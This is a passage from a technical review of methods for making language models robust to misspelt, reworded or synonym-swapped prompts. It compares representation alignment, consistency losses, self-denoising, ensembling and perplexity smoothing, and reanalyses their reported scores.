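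### A fixed target in the middle of the model

Agrawal and colleagues' version is simpler. It takes pairs of clean and perturbed texts and minimises

1 − cos( h̄(clean), h̄(perturbed) )

where h̄ is the average of the token vectors at one layer. For Llama 3 8B this is layer 16 of 32. Flan-T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer, and Agrawal and colleagues use the encoder's last layer. They describe no negative pairs and no cross-entropy term, so right answers play no part in this training.

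Training updates only low-rank adapters and leaves the model's original weights frozen. The clean text goes through the model with the adapters switched off, and the perturbed text goes through with them on. The clean text therefore always produces the same average vector, and the adapters learn to move the perturbed text's average towards it. In Llama 3, a loss measured at layer 16 can train only the adapters up to that layer. The upper half of the model is unchanged, but its input should be closer to what a clean instruction would produce.

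Outside training, instructions aren't labelled as clean or perturbed. Accuracy on clean instructions was 79.8%, but it would have stayed at 80.1% with the adapters off, which suggests that they stayed on for every instruction. If so, adapters trained only on perturbed text barely reduced accuracy on clean instructions.

Because the target is fixed, this training can at best make a perturbed instruction work roughly as well as the clean one, whereas CoIN can also improve the model's performance on the task. PDR doesn't measure that kind of improvement, so it is a fair measure of what Agrawal and colleagues' method is meant to do.

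### Comparing answer probabilities instead

Output consistency training doesn't require choosing which internal vectors to match, because every wording leads to probabilities over the same set of tokens. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, developed a version called PPCL for voice assistants. Their model had to identify what a user wanted, such as setting an alarm, and pick out details such as the time. They altered the user's request (the item) rather than the instruction.

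The PPCL loss is a weighted sum of three terms: cross-entropy on the clean request, cross-entropy on the perturbed request, and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities P and Q.

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If two distributions assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to "positive", it is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. JS divergence compares both distributions with their average and is 0.06 in either order.

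Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with different combinations of the terms. The table gives the PDR for identifying what the user wanted. "Sound-alikes" are requests such as "give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite".

| Terms in the loss | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Clean cross-entropy and JS | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.078 |
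| Clean and perturbed cross-entropy | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| All three | 0.087 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Most of the improvement came from training the model on the right answers to perturbed requests. Without those answers, the JS term removed only about a tenth of the damage. With them, it made a worthwhile difference for synonyms and paraphrases but hardly any for sound-alikes. The JS term may be weak because JS cannot exceed about 0.69, while cross-entropy has no upper limit and so corrects confident mistakes much more strongly. Qiang and colleagues also had to tune the weights of the three terms for each dataset.

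A more recent method, CoIPO, borrows the idea of negatives from CoIN but applies it to answer probabilities. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, take a noisy prompt, its clean version and a clean prompt for an unrelated task, and attach the same correct label to all three. For a misspelt sentiment instruction, the unrelated prompt might ask about grammar, and all three would end in "positive". The loss, added up over the tokens of the label, is

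KL(noisy‖clean) − KL(noisy‖unrelated)

Lowering the loss brings the noisy prompt's probabilities closer to the clean prompt's and moves them away from the unrelated prompt's. CoIPO's name refers to direct preference optimisation, a common training method that compares two answers to one prompt, whereas CoIPO compares two prompts for one answer.

The formula puts no upper limit on the divergence from the unrelated prompt, so in theory training could keep lowering the loss by pushing that prompt's predictions further away, without helping the noisy prompt. The formula also has no cross-entropy term to reward the right label. CoIPO still scored higher on average than CoIN in Yang and colleagues' own tests, so these problems evidently did not ruin the method in practice.

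### Shifts with no text behind them

All these methods need examples of altered text. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) propose latent adversarial paraphrasing, which alters the model's hidden states directly instead. It is meant for paraphrased questions to a chatbot, not misspelt instructions for a fixed task.

They began with 100 user queries, each with ten paraphrases, and Llama 2 13B. The paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to lie further from the original query than two paraphrases typically lay from each other. Distance also correlated with loss of quality, though only moderately (rank correlation 0.36). The comparison of distances is not quite like for like, because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases and they may resemble each other more than any of them resembles the original.

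For each training example, the method then does the following:

1. It computes the model's loss J₀ on the reference answer.
2. With the weights frozen, it adds a shift δ to the hidden states after one layer and makes δ as large as possible, provided that the new loss J_δ stays within a small margin ε of J₀.
3. With δ frozen, it updates the weights to reduce J_δ.

A penalty enforces the limit in step 2, and its weight grows whenever the loss strays too far. Some examples skip the search and go through ordinary fine-tuning. The model learns to give a good answer even though its internal state has moved, so the method has the same goal as representation alignment but does not pull two representations together.

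Earlier latent adversarial training looked for the most harmful shift within a size limit, whereas Fu and Barez look for the largest shift, δ, within a limit on the loss. They reason that a real paraphrase should barely change the loss, so the limit keeps δ close to the original meaning. But the defence is meant for paraphrases that do make the model perform worse, and a tight limit may exclude shifts that resemble them.

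The results are modest. The win rate is the probability that GPT-4o mini preferred the tested model's answer over GPT-4's answer to the original query. The worst-case win rate uses only the least successful wording of each query.

| Model | Average, ordinary fine-tuning | Average, new method | Worst case, ordinary fine-tuning | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4% | 15.5% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
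| Mistral 7B | 12.6% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.2% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

On Llama 3, training for consistent outputs across paraphrases had a better worst case than the new method, at 3.1%, though its average was only 11.6%. On Mistral, adding paraphrases to the training data did about as well in the worst case as the new method. The Llama 2 figures come from only 40 queries. In a separate experiment on Llama 3, the new method's worst-case rate was 5.0%, compared with 2.0% here. Chance or details of the set-up may therefore affect the results by more than the 0.6-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

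The gap between the best and worst wording was still about 48 points for Llama 3. A further round of preference training produced a clearer benefit, with an average of 31.5% against 24.6% for a model that had ordinary fine-tuning first, but the worst case still improved by only 0.3 points.

### Which layer to align

Agrawal and colleagues chose the middle layer as a compromise. They expected lower layers to capture basic features, which might be enough for misspellings, and higher layers to capture meaning in context, which might matter more for replaced words. They did not test this by comparing layers. Fu and Barez varied the layer at which they added their shift to Mistral. Layers 12 and 20 did slightly better, but the average win rate changed little. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Liu and colleagues (2025) first measured which layers differ most between wordings and then trained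 only those.

The position of the aligned layer also affects the two models in the 2025 comparison differently. Agrawal and colleagues align the last layer of Flan-T5's encoder, which is where the decoder gets its information about the input. In Llama 3, any difference remaining at layer 16 passes through another 16 layers, which may shrink or amplify it. Tokens in the item also draw on the instruction's vectors in the lower layers, where the loss does not penalise differences.

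However, the training pairs contain only instructions, without the items they apply to, which suits Llama 3 better than Flan-T5. Each token in Llama 3 can use only the tokens before it, so an instruction that comes first has the same vectors whatever item follows. Flan-T5's encoder reads in both directions, so adding an item such as a film review changes the instruction's vectors, and the alignment learned without the review may not carry over fully.

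### One token or an average

CoIN uses the last token because Yan and colleagues got better results from it than from taking the average or maximum over all tokens. In a model like Alpaca, the last token is the only one that can draw on the whole input. But CoIN's last token comes at the end of the answer, which is the same for an example and its partner. The model can therefore make the two last-token states similar by representing the answer, without treating the instructions any more alike. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* concludes from a 2026 re-test that CoIN aligns labels rather than prompts.

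Agrawal and colleagues average over the instruction's tokens, which avoids that shortcut and works for texts of different lengths. But very different sets of vectors can have the same average, and one badly misread word in a 20-word instruction contributes little to it, so averaging may hide a typo. PPCL has a similar problem when a paraphrase changes the length of the output, because it then averages the probabilities over all the output tokens before comparing them, which discards the tokens' order.

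### Whether to include negatives

If similarity were the only goal and every representation could change, a model could minimise the loss by giving all instructions the same vector, which would make it useless. CoIN prevents this with negatives, which are examples with different answers whose representations must stay apart. Agrawal and colleagues' method has no negatives, but it gives each clean text its own fixed target. A sentiment instruction and a grammar instruction have different targets, so one vector cannot match both.

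In methods that compare probabilities, cross-entropy usually prevents the model from giving the same probabilities for every input, because such a model would get many answers wrong and its cross-entropy would be high.

### What goes into the training set

CoIN's results show that training on paraphrases can carry over to misspellings. Yang and colleagues instead picked a character-, word- or sentence-level edit at random for each training pair. Their tests use the same broad types of edit, so success is easier to achieve but is weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar noise.

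Agrawal and colleagues' training set, AdvMix, contains 2,882 pairs of clean and perturbed texts from 11 attack methods. These include DeepWordBug and TextFooler, so the aligned model had already been trained on both kinds of edit used in the later tests. About 88% of the pairs come from a benchmark called AdvGLUE, where the perturbed texts are task items, such as pairs of questions or sentences. Only 352 pairs are instructions, all for a single paraphrase-detection dataset that the tests did not use. The model therefore had to apply what it learned mainly from perturbed items to perturbed instructions for other tasks.

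## What did the direct comparison of the defences find?

Both methods reduced the damage from misspelt instructions in the 2025 comparison, and ensembling removed about half of it. Self-denoising, which asks a language model to restore the instruction, did much better on misspellings, so Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the other two "may be unsuitable for more subtle perturbations". Their scores don't show that the two methods fail on subtle edits, only that they do worse than self-denoising.

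### Models, tasks and instructions

The two models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. Both had to carry out three tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests:

- CoLA has about 1,000 sentences, which the model labels as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable.
- QNLI has about 5,500 pairs of a question and a passage, and the model decides whether the passage contains the answer.
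- SST-2 is the set of about 1,800 film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative.

Each task had six instructions from the PromptBench library. Three describe the task directly, and three begin by giving the model a role, such as a "grammar check tool". Agrawal and colleagues tested two models on three tasks, which gives 36 combinations of model, task and instruction. They perturbed the instruction in each combination with both TextFooler and DeepWordBug, so every PDR for one type of edit is an average over 36 cases.

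### Self-denoising

In the simplest version, the model repairs the instruction once and then uses the repaired version to carry out the task. The three worked examples in the repair prompt are all instructions for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another. Agrawal and colleagues got better validation results from these than from examples that covered several tasks. All three examples show replaced words, not misspellings. In one, "penalty" replaces "sentences", presumably because TextFooler's synonym table doesn't distinguish grammatical sentences from prison sentences. The examples therefore show the model how to undo TextFooler's edits but not DeepWordBug's misspellings.

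The iterated version feeds each repair back in with the same prompt until the text stops changing, up to a maximum of five calls. At temperature 0 the same input should always give the same output, so once a call returns the text unchanged, further calls would do the same.

For the third version, Agrawal and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to make repairs. They used AdvMix, the same 2,882 pairs they had used to train the alignment adapters. The pairs are mostly general text rather than instructions, and none comes from the three test tasks. The model learned to produce the clean text when given the perturbed text and the repair prompt.

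Fine-tuned self-denoising also used the same adapter settings as alignment, with ten passes through the data in batches of four, or about 7,200 updates. Comparing the two is unusually informative because they shared these settings and learned from the same examples, but alignment learned to match internal vectors while self-denoising learned to rewrite text. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuned self-denoising also had the three worked examples and up to five attempts.

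The term "self-denoising" had a slightly different meaning in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023). There, the defence itself adds the noise by masking words in the input, and the model fills in the gaps before making its prediction. Unlike the 2025 version, this method guarantees that small changes to the input cannot alter the result. It does this through a form of randomised smoothing, which combines predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

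### Perplexity smoothing

Randomised smoothing also inspired the fourth defence in the comparison, perplexity smoothing. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Misspelt or ungrammatical text usually has a high perplexity, so a low value might indicate that the instruction is intact.

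Agrawal and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to compute perplexity, and proceeded as follows:

1. They deleted each word in turn, apart from stop words and class labels, and ranked the words by how much the deletion changed the perplexity.
2. They replaced the top-ranked word with a mask, and DistilRoBERTa, a small model that fills gaps in text, proposed five words for the gap.
3. They kept the five versions with the lowest perplexity and repeated the process with the next word, for up to ten words.

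This made the damage worse. One likely reason is that the mask hides the misspelt word from the model that has to replace it. A reader can recognise "clahsify" as "classify", but DistilRoBERTa had only the surrounding words to go on, which the attack may also have damaged. Choosing words for low perplexity also favours ordinary phrasing, whether or not the meaning is right. The sentiment instruction has only about five words that are neither stop words nor labels, so a limit of ten allows the method to replace all of them, and the result could be a fluent description of a different task.

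On clean instructions, smoothing cost less than a point of accuracy. The intact context probably made the original words easy to guess.

### The scores

| Defence | Accuracy, clean instructions | PDR, word-level edits | PDR, character-level edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.174 | 0.077 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 79.3% | 0.182 | 0.110 |
| Instruction ensembling | 80.0% | 0.130 | 0.037 |
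| Representation alignment | 79.8% | 0.113 | 0.053 |
| Self-denoising, one call | 80.0% | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Self-denoising, iterated | 80.0% | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterated | 79.1% | 0.072 | 0.030 |

Multiplying the clean accuracy by (1 − PDR) roughly estimates the accuracy on perturbed prompts. With a misspelt instruction, accuracy was about 74% without a defence, 76% with alignment, 77% with ensembling and 79% with one call of self-denoising. With replaced words, it was about 66% without a defence, 70% with ensembling or one call of self-denoising, 71% with alignment and 73% with the fine-tuned repairer.

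Iterating added little, which suggests that the model usually made whatever repairs it could on the first call. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, but it did not always help. Adding it to the iterated version cut the PDR for word-level edits from 0.125 to 0.072 but doubled the PDR for character-level edits from 0.015 to 0.030. Agrawal and colleagues give no score for a fine-tuned model that makes only one call.

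Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean instructions by about a point. If that drop isn't noise, the rough accuracies above imply that fine-tuned self-denoising beats having no defence only when more than about one instruction in eight is perturbed by TextFooler, or one in four by DeepWordBug. Ordinary typing mistakes do less harm than edits chosen by a search, so the threshold for them would be higher. The versions without fine-tuning barely reduced accuracy on clean instructions.

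### What share of the loss did each defence remove?

Word-level edits did more than twice as much damage as character-level edits to begin with, so the remaining PDRs do not show directly which type of edit a defence handles better. A fairer measure is the share of the original loss that the defence removed:

share removed = 1 − (PDR with the defence ÷ PDR without it)

For ensembling on character-level edits, this is 1 − 0.037/0.077, or 52%.

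| Defence | Word-level edits | Character-level edits |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity smoothing | −5% | −43% |
| Instruction ensembling | 25% | 52% |
| Representation alignment | 35% | 31% |
| Self-denoising, one call | 25% | 79% |
| Self-denoising, iterated | 28% | 81% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterated | 59% | 61% |

Ensembling removed twice as large a share of the loss from misspellings as from replaced words, which is the opposite of what the suggestion implies. If it had removed only 25% in both cases, its PDR for character-level edits would have been 0.058 instead of 0.037. Alignment removed about a third of the loss from either type. The small difference between the two types fits the suggestion, but it is far too small to call alignment unsuitable for misspellings.

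Agrawal and colleagues also give a single average improvement for each defence: 33.3% for ensembling, 33.8% for alignment, 41.7% for one call of self-denoising, 44.3% for iterated self-denoising and 59.2% for fine-tuned self-denoising. Ensembling and alignment are nearly tied on these figures, but the averages are based on total PDR. Word-level edits account for 69% of that total without a defence, so they count more than twice as much as character-level edits. If both types count equally, ensembling removes 39% of the loss and alignment 33%. Which of the two is better overall therefore depends on which edits a user expects.

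### Does the suggestion about subtle edits hold?

The suggestion starts from a correct observation by Agrawal and colleagues that ensembling and alignment do worse than self-denoising mostly because of DeepWordBug. Ensembling and one call of self-denoising have the same PDR for word-level edits, so the whole difference between their averages comes from misspellings. Alignment is better than one call of self-denoising by 0.017 on word-level edits but worse by 0.037 on character-level edits.

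However, a defence can be worse than the best alternative and still be useful. Whether the two methods suit subtle edits depends on what one compares them with:

- Compared with no defence, both help. Ensembling removes about half of the loss from misspellings and alignment almost a third.
- Compared with their own performance on word-level edits, ensembling does better on misspellings and alignment does about equally well.
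- Compared with self-denoising, both do clearly worse. Ensembling leaves more than twice as much loss from misspellings and alignment more than three times as much.

Only the last comparison supports the suggestion. It still matters for choosing a defence, because one call of self-denoising takes far less computation than running every item five times. There is little reason to use this kind of ensembling against misspellings when self-denoising works better.

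The results also only weakly support the other half of the suggestion, that both methods are effective against large changes of meaning. On word-level edits, the vote over five repairs did no better than one repair. Alignment beat self-denoising without fine-tuning, but it removed 35% of the loss, while self-denoising fine-tuned on the same pairs removed 59%. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether repairing an instruction and then giving it to an aligned model would work better than either step alone.

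One can also measure the benefit as the absolute reduction in PDR instead of as a share. Ensembling then does about equally well on both types, reducing PDR by 0.044 on word-level edits and 0.040 on character-level edits. Alignment looks much better on word-level edits, where it reduces PDR by 0.061, compared with 0.024 on character-level edits. This is the best numerical support for the suggestion, but it comes mostly from the difference in the starting losses, since even a perfect defence could reduce the PDR for character-level edits by only 0.077.

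The comparison also cannot show that subtlety is what matters. DeepWordBug changes letters and TextFooler changes whole words, so the attacks differ in the kind of edit as well as in how similar the result is to the original, and either difference may affect how well a defence works. The similarity scores are also fairly close. In Agrawal and colleagues' plot, scores range from roughly 0.90 to 0.96 for TextFooler and from 0.94 to 1.00 for DeepWordBug, so even the "substantially" different instructions score above 0.9.

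The correlations between similarity and PDR do not settle this, because they relate similarity to the damage an edit does, not to how much of that damage a defence removes. They were slightly stronger when Agrawal and colleagues used ranks instead of raw values, at −0.733 for character-level edits and −0.593 for word-level ones. The plotted values are averages over models, tasks and instructions, and averaging can make a relationship look stronger than it is for individual instructions. A direct test would compare the share of the loss that each defence removed for subtle and less subtle edits of the same type.

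### Differences between models and tasks

Llama 3 was much more fragile than Flan-T5, with a PDR of 0.192 against 0.059 when there was no defence. Agrawal and colleagues also give averages for each task, from which one can calculate these shares of the loss removed:

| Defence | Llama 3 | Flan-T5 | CoLA | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ensembling | 26% | 56% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
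| Representation alignment | 35% | 31% | 49% | 16% | 40% |
| Self-denoising, one call | 36% | 58% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Self-denoising, iterated | 38% | 64% | 48% | 35% | 51% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterated | 57% | 64% | 46% | 56% | 73% |

No method was best in every column. Alignment removed the largest share on CoLA and the smallest on QNLI. Ensembling was nearly as good as one call of self-denoising on Flan-T5, and alignment was nearly as good on Llama 3.

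Ensembling removed similar shares of the loss on Llama 3 (26%) and on word-level edits (25%), where the original losses were large. It removed larger shares on Flan-T5 (56%) and on character-level edits (52%), where the losses were small. Ensembling may therefore do relatively well wherever the damage is mild, and misspellings may be just one example. Separating the effect of mild damage from that of misspellings would require the scores for each model on each type of edit, but Agrawal and colleagues report only the averages. The averages also don't show whether ensembling's advantage on misspellings appears in both models or only in one.

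### How uncertain are the scores?

Agrawal and colleagues report no error bars or confidence intervals. PromptRobust offers a rough guide to the uncertainty, since the standard deviation of the PDR there was often as large as its average. If that also held here, the standard error of an average over 36 cases would be a sixth of the average, or about 0.03 for word-level edits without a defence and 0.013 for character-level edits.

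By this standard, the difference on word-level edits between alignment (0.113) and ensembling (0.130) could easily be chance. The difference on character-level edits between alignment (0.053) and self-denoising (0.016) is more likely to be real. The standard is a crude guess, though, because the defences started from the same clean instructions, which makes comparisons between them more precise than the individual averages, while the 36 cases involve only two models and three tasks, so they are not fully independent. The numbers give no sign that ensembling works worse on subtle edits, but it is less certain that it works twice as well on them.

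It is also unclear whether the search for harmful edits took each defence into account. In their formula for PDR, Agrawal and colleagues write the perturbed instruction as P(i), which depends on the clean instruction i but not on the defence. Taken literally, the formula means that every defence faced the same perturbed instructions. But they describe the goal of the search only as the largest drop in performance, which could mean the performance of the model with its defence switched on. In the guide to their code, they explain how to run "attack pipelines" but do not specify what the search attacks.

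If the search targeted only the undefended model, the scores measure how well each defence handles edits already found to harm that model. These scores are relevant to accidental mistakes, or to an attacker who does not know about the defence. An attacker who could test edits against the defended model would look for ones the defence fails to repair, such as a misspelling that produces another real word. The PDRs could then be much higher, and the defences could rank differently.

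Such a search would also make the defences look more effective than they are. It picks the most harmful variant it can find, and part of that harm may be specific to one model and one exact string of characters. Almost any rewording might then recover some accuracy, even if it didn't repair the instruction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because perplexity smoothing also rewords the instruction and made the results worse.

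If the search did run separately against each defence, the PDRs are closer to a worst case. The comparison would then be fair in a different sense, because each defence would have been tested on edits chosen to defeat it. But the repairs for the vote involve random sampling, so the search might have kept an edit because of one unlucky set of repairs.

### Self-denoising outside classification

The two models were small even by 2025 standards, and two-way classification is among the simplest tasks for a language model. Agrawal and colleagues propose testing larger models, other kinds of task and paraphrased instructions next. The case against the two defences on misspellings depends on how well self-denoising did, and self-denoising did not do as well in two later tests on writing code.

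*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used iterated self-denoising on two models with about 7 billion parameters. Both tests, HumanEval and MBPP, are sets of short Python problems. Each prompt describes a different problem, so the perturbed text is an item and the model has to repair each one separately. The score is the percentage of problems for which the model's first program passes all the tests.

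| Model and problems | Typos, no defence | Typos, self-denoising | Missing prepositions, no defence | Missing prepositions, self-denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 22.0% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 11.3% |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | 20.8% | 3.3% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 30.0% | 1.4% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP | 19.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 50.5% |

Self-denoising made things worse in six of the eight cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama may have struggled to repair text because their version had not been trained to follow instructions. They also suggest that HumanEval's longer prompts, which average 232 characters against MBPP's 88, give the model more chances to change the meaning by accident. But the fall from 30.0% to 1.4% looks too large to come from small changes of meaning. HumanEval's prompts contain worked examples and the first line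 of the program, and a repair that altered or dropped that line could make a correct program fail.

The undefended scores are low because Liu and colleagues kept only prompts for which the perturbation had reduced the success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The table therefore covers the worst-affected prompts, not typical misspelt ones. This selection should, if anything, make a defence look better, because some of the drops would have been due to chance and would shrink on a second attempt.

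Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, where they did not select prompts in this way. They tried iterated self-denoising on three models with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters, three sets of problems and three types of edit. It raised the score in 15 of the 27 combinations and lowered it in nine. On average, it raised the score by 1.1 points with character-level edits, but lowered it by 0.2 points with word-level edits and 0.8 points with reworded paragraphs. As in the 2025 comparison, misspellings were the easiest edits to repair, but the benefit was far less than 79% of the loss.

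Using a larger model to repair the prompts did not make repair safer. When Yang and colleagues used a model with 480 billion parameters, scores on the reworded paragraphs fell by an average of 12.6 points. In one combination the score dropped from 46.6% to 0.2%, probably because the repaired prompts no longer contained something the tests needed, such as the function's name. Their own method uses repaired prompts only during training. If a repair makes a prompt more than 50% longer or shorter, they discard it and keep the perturbed prompt. This check would not catch a repair that changes a single important word.

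## Why might the two defences lag on spelling errors?

With misspelt instructions, ensembling was about 1.7 points less accurate than one call of self-denoising, and alignment was about 3 points less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that this was because the edits are subtle, but they did not test that or any other cause. Six more specific explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

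### Misspellings are easy to undo

A misspelt word usually has only one plausible original. "Clahsify" is one letter away from "classify", and no other common word is as close. But if a perturbation replaces "sentiment" with "emotion", the phrase "the emotion of the given text" still reads correctly and gives no sign of the original word. If one rewrite restores the exact text, the PDR for that instruction is 0 and no other defence can do noticeably better. Ensembling and alignment would then look weak only because spelling errors are so easy for self-denoising to correct.

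The scores fit this explanation, since self-denoising did far better on misspellings than on replaced words, even though the examples in its prompt show only replaced words. But the evidence is indirect, because Agrawal and colleagues measured accuracy after the repair, not how often the repair matched the original. Counting exact matches would be a quick check. A harder test would use only misspellings that produce another real word, such as "test" for "text". If easy repair explains the gap, self-denoising should lose much of its lead on these misspellings.

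Korean groups letters into syllable blocks, so a typing error often turns one valid block into another. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, gave misspelt exam questions to KoGEC, a model trained to correct Korean text. It repaired simple errors that left a stray letter visible, but missed errors that produced valid syllables. It also turned a badly damaged question about "accounting information" into a fluent one about "information". These are selected examples, with no count of how often each outcome occurred, and a large language model might do better than a specialised corrector like KoGEC. DeepWordBug's English misspellings are mostly non-words, which are easier to spot.

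### Random sampling introduces new mistakes

Ensembling uses the self-denoising prompt but samples at temperature 1 instead of 0, so a rewrite can include an unlikely token. Suppose an instruction has 25 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98. At temperature 0 it restores the instruction perfectly, but at temperature 1 the chance of a perfect copy is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The chance that at least three of five copies are perfect is then about 69%.

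When a word has been replaced, the most likely repair is often wrong, so random variation does less harm and may sometimes produce a better wording. That would explain why ensembling matched self-denoising on word-level edits but did worse on misspellings.

Sampling is almost certainly involved. At temperature 0 all five rewrites would be identical, and the vote would return the same answers as self-denoising. The gap must therefore come from sampling, unless it is noise or the search found different edits for each defence. How sampling does harm is still conjecture. On clean instructions, five sampled rewrites gave the same accuracy as a single rewrite at temperature 0. An imperfect copy may still be a good instruction, and the model may give the right tokens higher probabilities when it only has to copy.

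One could test this by scoring each of the five rewrites separately to see which of them changed the task, and by repeating the vote at temperatures between 0 and 1. If bad rewrites are the problem, a lower temperature should improve results on misspellings but have little effect on replaced words, or even make those results worse.

### All five rewrites start from the same damaged text

If a misspelling leads the model to the wrong word once, it will probably do so in several of the five rewrites. Shared mistakes limit how much a vote can gain over a single rewrite, but they do not explain why the vote did worse, because five rewrites that only repeated the single one's mistakes would give the same result. Shared mistakes should also matter more for replaced words, where the original meaning may be gone, and there the vote matched the single rewrite. This is therefore the weakest of the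 six explanations for misspellings, although it probably helps to explain why ensembling did not do better on replaced words.

This explanation is also untested, because Agrawal and colleagues do not report how often the five versions failed on the same items. An experiment could misspell the clean instruction in five different ways, rewrite each version once at temperature 1, and take a vote. This would involve the same amount of randomness and computation as before, but the five versions would no longer share the same damage. Any improvement would show how much the shared starting point reduces performance. The method would not be a usable defence, since a real system receives only one damaged copy.

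### Averaging can hide one bad word

The alignment loss compares averages over all the token vectors, so a large change to one token may hardly affect it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An instruction has 20 tokens, and their average vector has length 1. A perturbation moves k of the token vectors by a distance of 4, all in the same direction and at right angles to the average. (Single vectors can be much longer than their average, because they partly cancel out.) The average then moves by 4k/20, and the loss is

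1 − cos = 1 − 1 ÷ √(1 + (4k/20)²)

| Tokens moved | Movement of the average | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.47 |

The loss is 24 times as large with eight tokens moved as with one. Training depends on how quickly the loss falls, which differs less but still substantially. A change to the adapters that shrinks every movement by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.0038 with eight tokens moved and 0.0004 with one. Heavily altered pairs would therefore dominate training, even though one misread word can change the task.

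In real models, unlike in the illustration, each token has drawn on others by the middle layer, so one misspelling can move many vectors. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) reports this spread in five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including the Llama 3 8B Instruct model from the 2025 comparison. Garg and Beck ran each model on a damaged prompt and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the clean prompt. In early layers, the replacement affected the answer most at the positions of the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at undamaged positions, and eventually at the last token. An average taken at the middle layer may therefore reflect a misspelling better than the table suggests.

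The scores are also evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Alignment removed about a third of the damage from each type of edit, but it should have done much worse on misspellings if its training had been blind to them.

There is better evidence that cosine similarity can miss the damage. Garg and Beck compared the last token's vector for clean prompts with its vector for the same prompts with the letters inside words shuffled. The cosine was often about as high when the model went on to answer wrongly as when it answered correctly. Linear probes, simple classifiers that use all the numbers in the vector, separated the two cases better, so the vectors contained information about the failure that the cosine often missed. This casts doubt on the cosine but not on averaging, because the comparison used only one token's vector. The misspellings were also in the questions and passages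 rather than in a fixed instruction.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, raise a similar concern about the text a model writes. They argue that a summary can stay similar overall while one crucial name or conclusion changes. Their training method, S2R2, cuts each summary into segments at punctuation marks, averages the token vectors within each segment, and matches the segments produced from clean and perturbed articles. If dᵤ is the drift of segment u, based on its cosine distance from the segments it matches, the loss is

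(average of the dᵤ) + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β dᵤ)

When β is large, the second term is close to the largest drift. Suppose one segment out of ten drifts by 0.5 and the others do not drift. The average drift is 0.05, but with β = 20 the second term is 0.50. S2R2 also adds a penalty that keeps the low-rank adapters small.

Li and colleagues compared S2R2 with SMART, an earlier method that compares whole outputs. They calculate PDR from overlap with a reference summary and report its absolute value, so 0 is still the best score. Their "typos" combine swapped letters with deleted words.

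| Model and test set | Typos, SMART | Typos, S2R2 | Synonyms, SMART | Synonyms, S2R2 | Paraphrases, SMART | Paraphrases, S2R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| T5, PubMed articles | 0.051 | 0.323 | 0.006 | 0.159 | 0.052 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B, PubMed articles | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.222 | 0.090 |

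If comparing whole outputs hides small local errors, S2R2 should do best on typos, but its real advantage over SMART was on paraphrases. On typos, it was about level with SMART in two settings and clearly worse in the other two. It did better on typos in both tests on a dataset not used in training (0.001 against 0.014, and 0.0003 against 0.003), but there was little room to improve on SMART there. Even these gains may not come from comparing segments, because Li and colleagues leave testing the segment loss without the adapter penalty to future work. It remains plausible that averaging hides small errors, but the S2R2 results are weak evidence that this matters for typos.

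A direct test would keep Agrawal and colleagues' training pairs and middle layer but replace the average with a word-by-word comparison that emphasises the word whose representation changes most. Misspelling leaves the words in order, so they are easy to match, for example by comparing the last token of each. If averaging causes the lag, the PDR for misspellings should fall proportionally more than the PDR for replaced words.

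### The training pairs include few misspelt instructions

The alignment adapters were probably trained on few misspelt instructions. Only about one in eight of the training pairs was an instruction, and only some of those can have been misspelt. The training pairs included some misspellings, because two of the attack methods, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, make letter edits, but Agrawal and colleagues do not say how many pairs came from each method.

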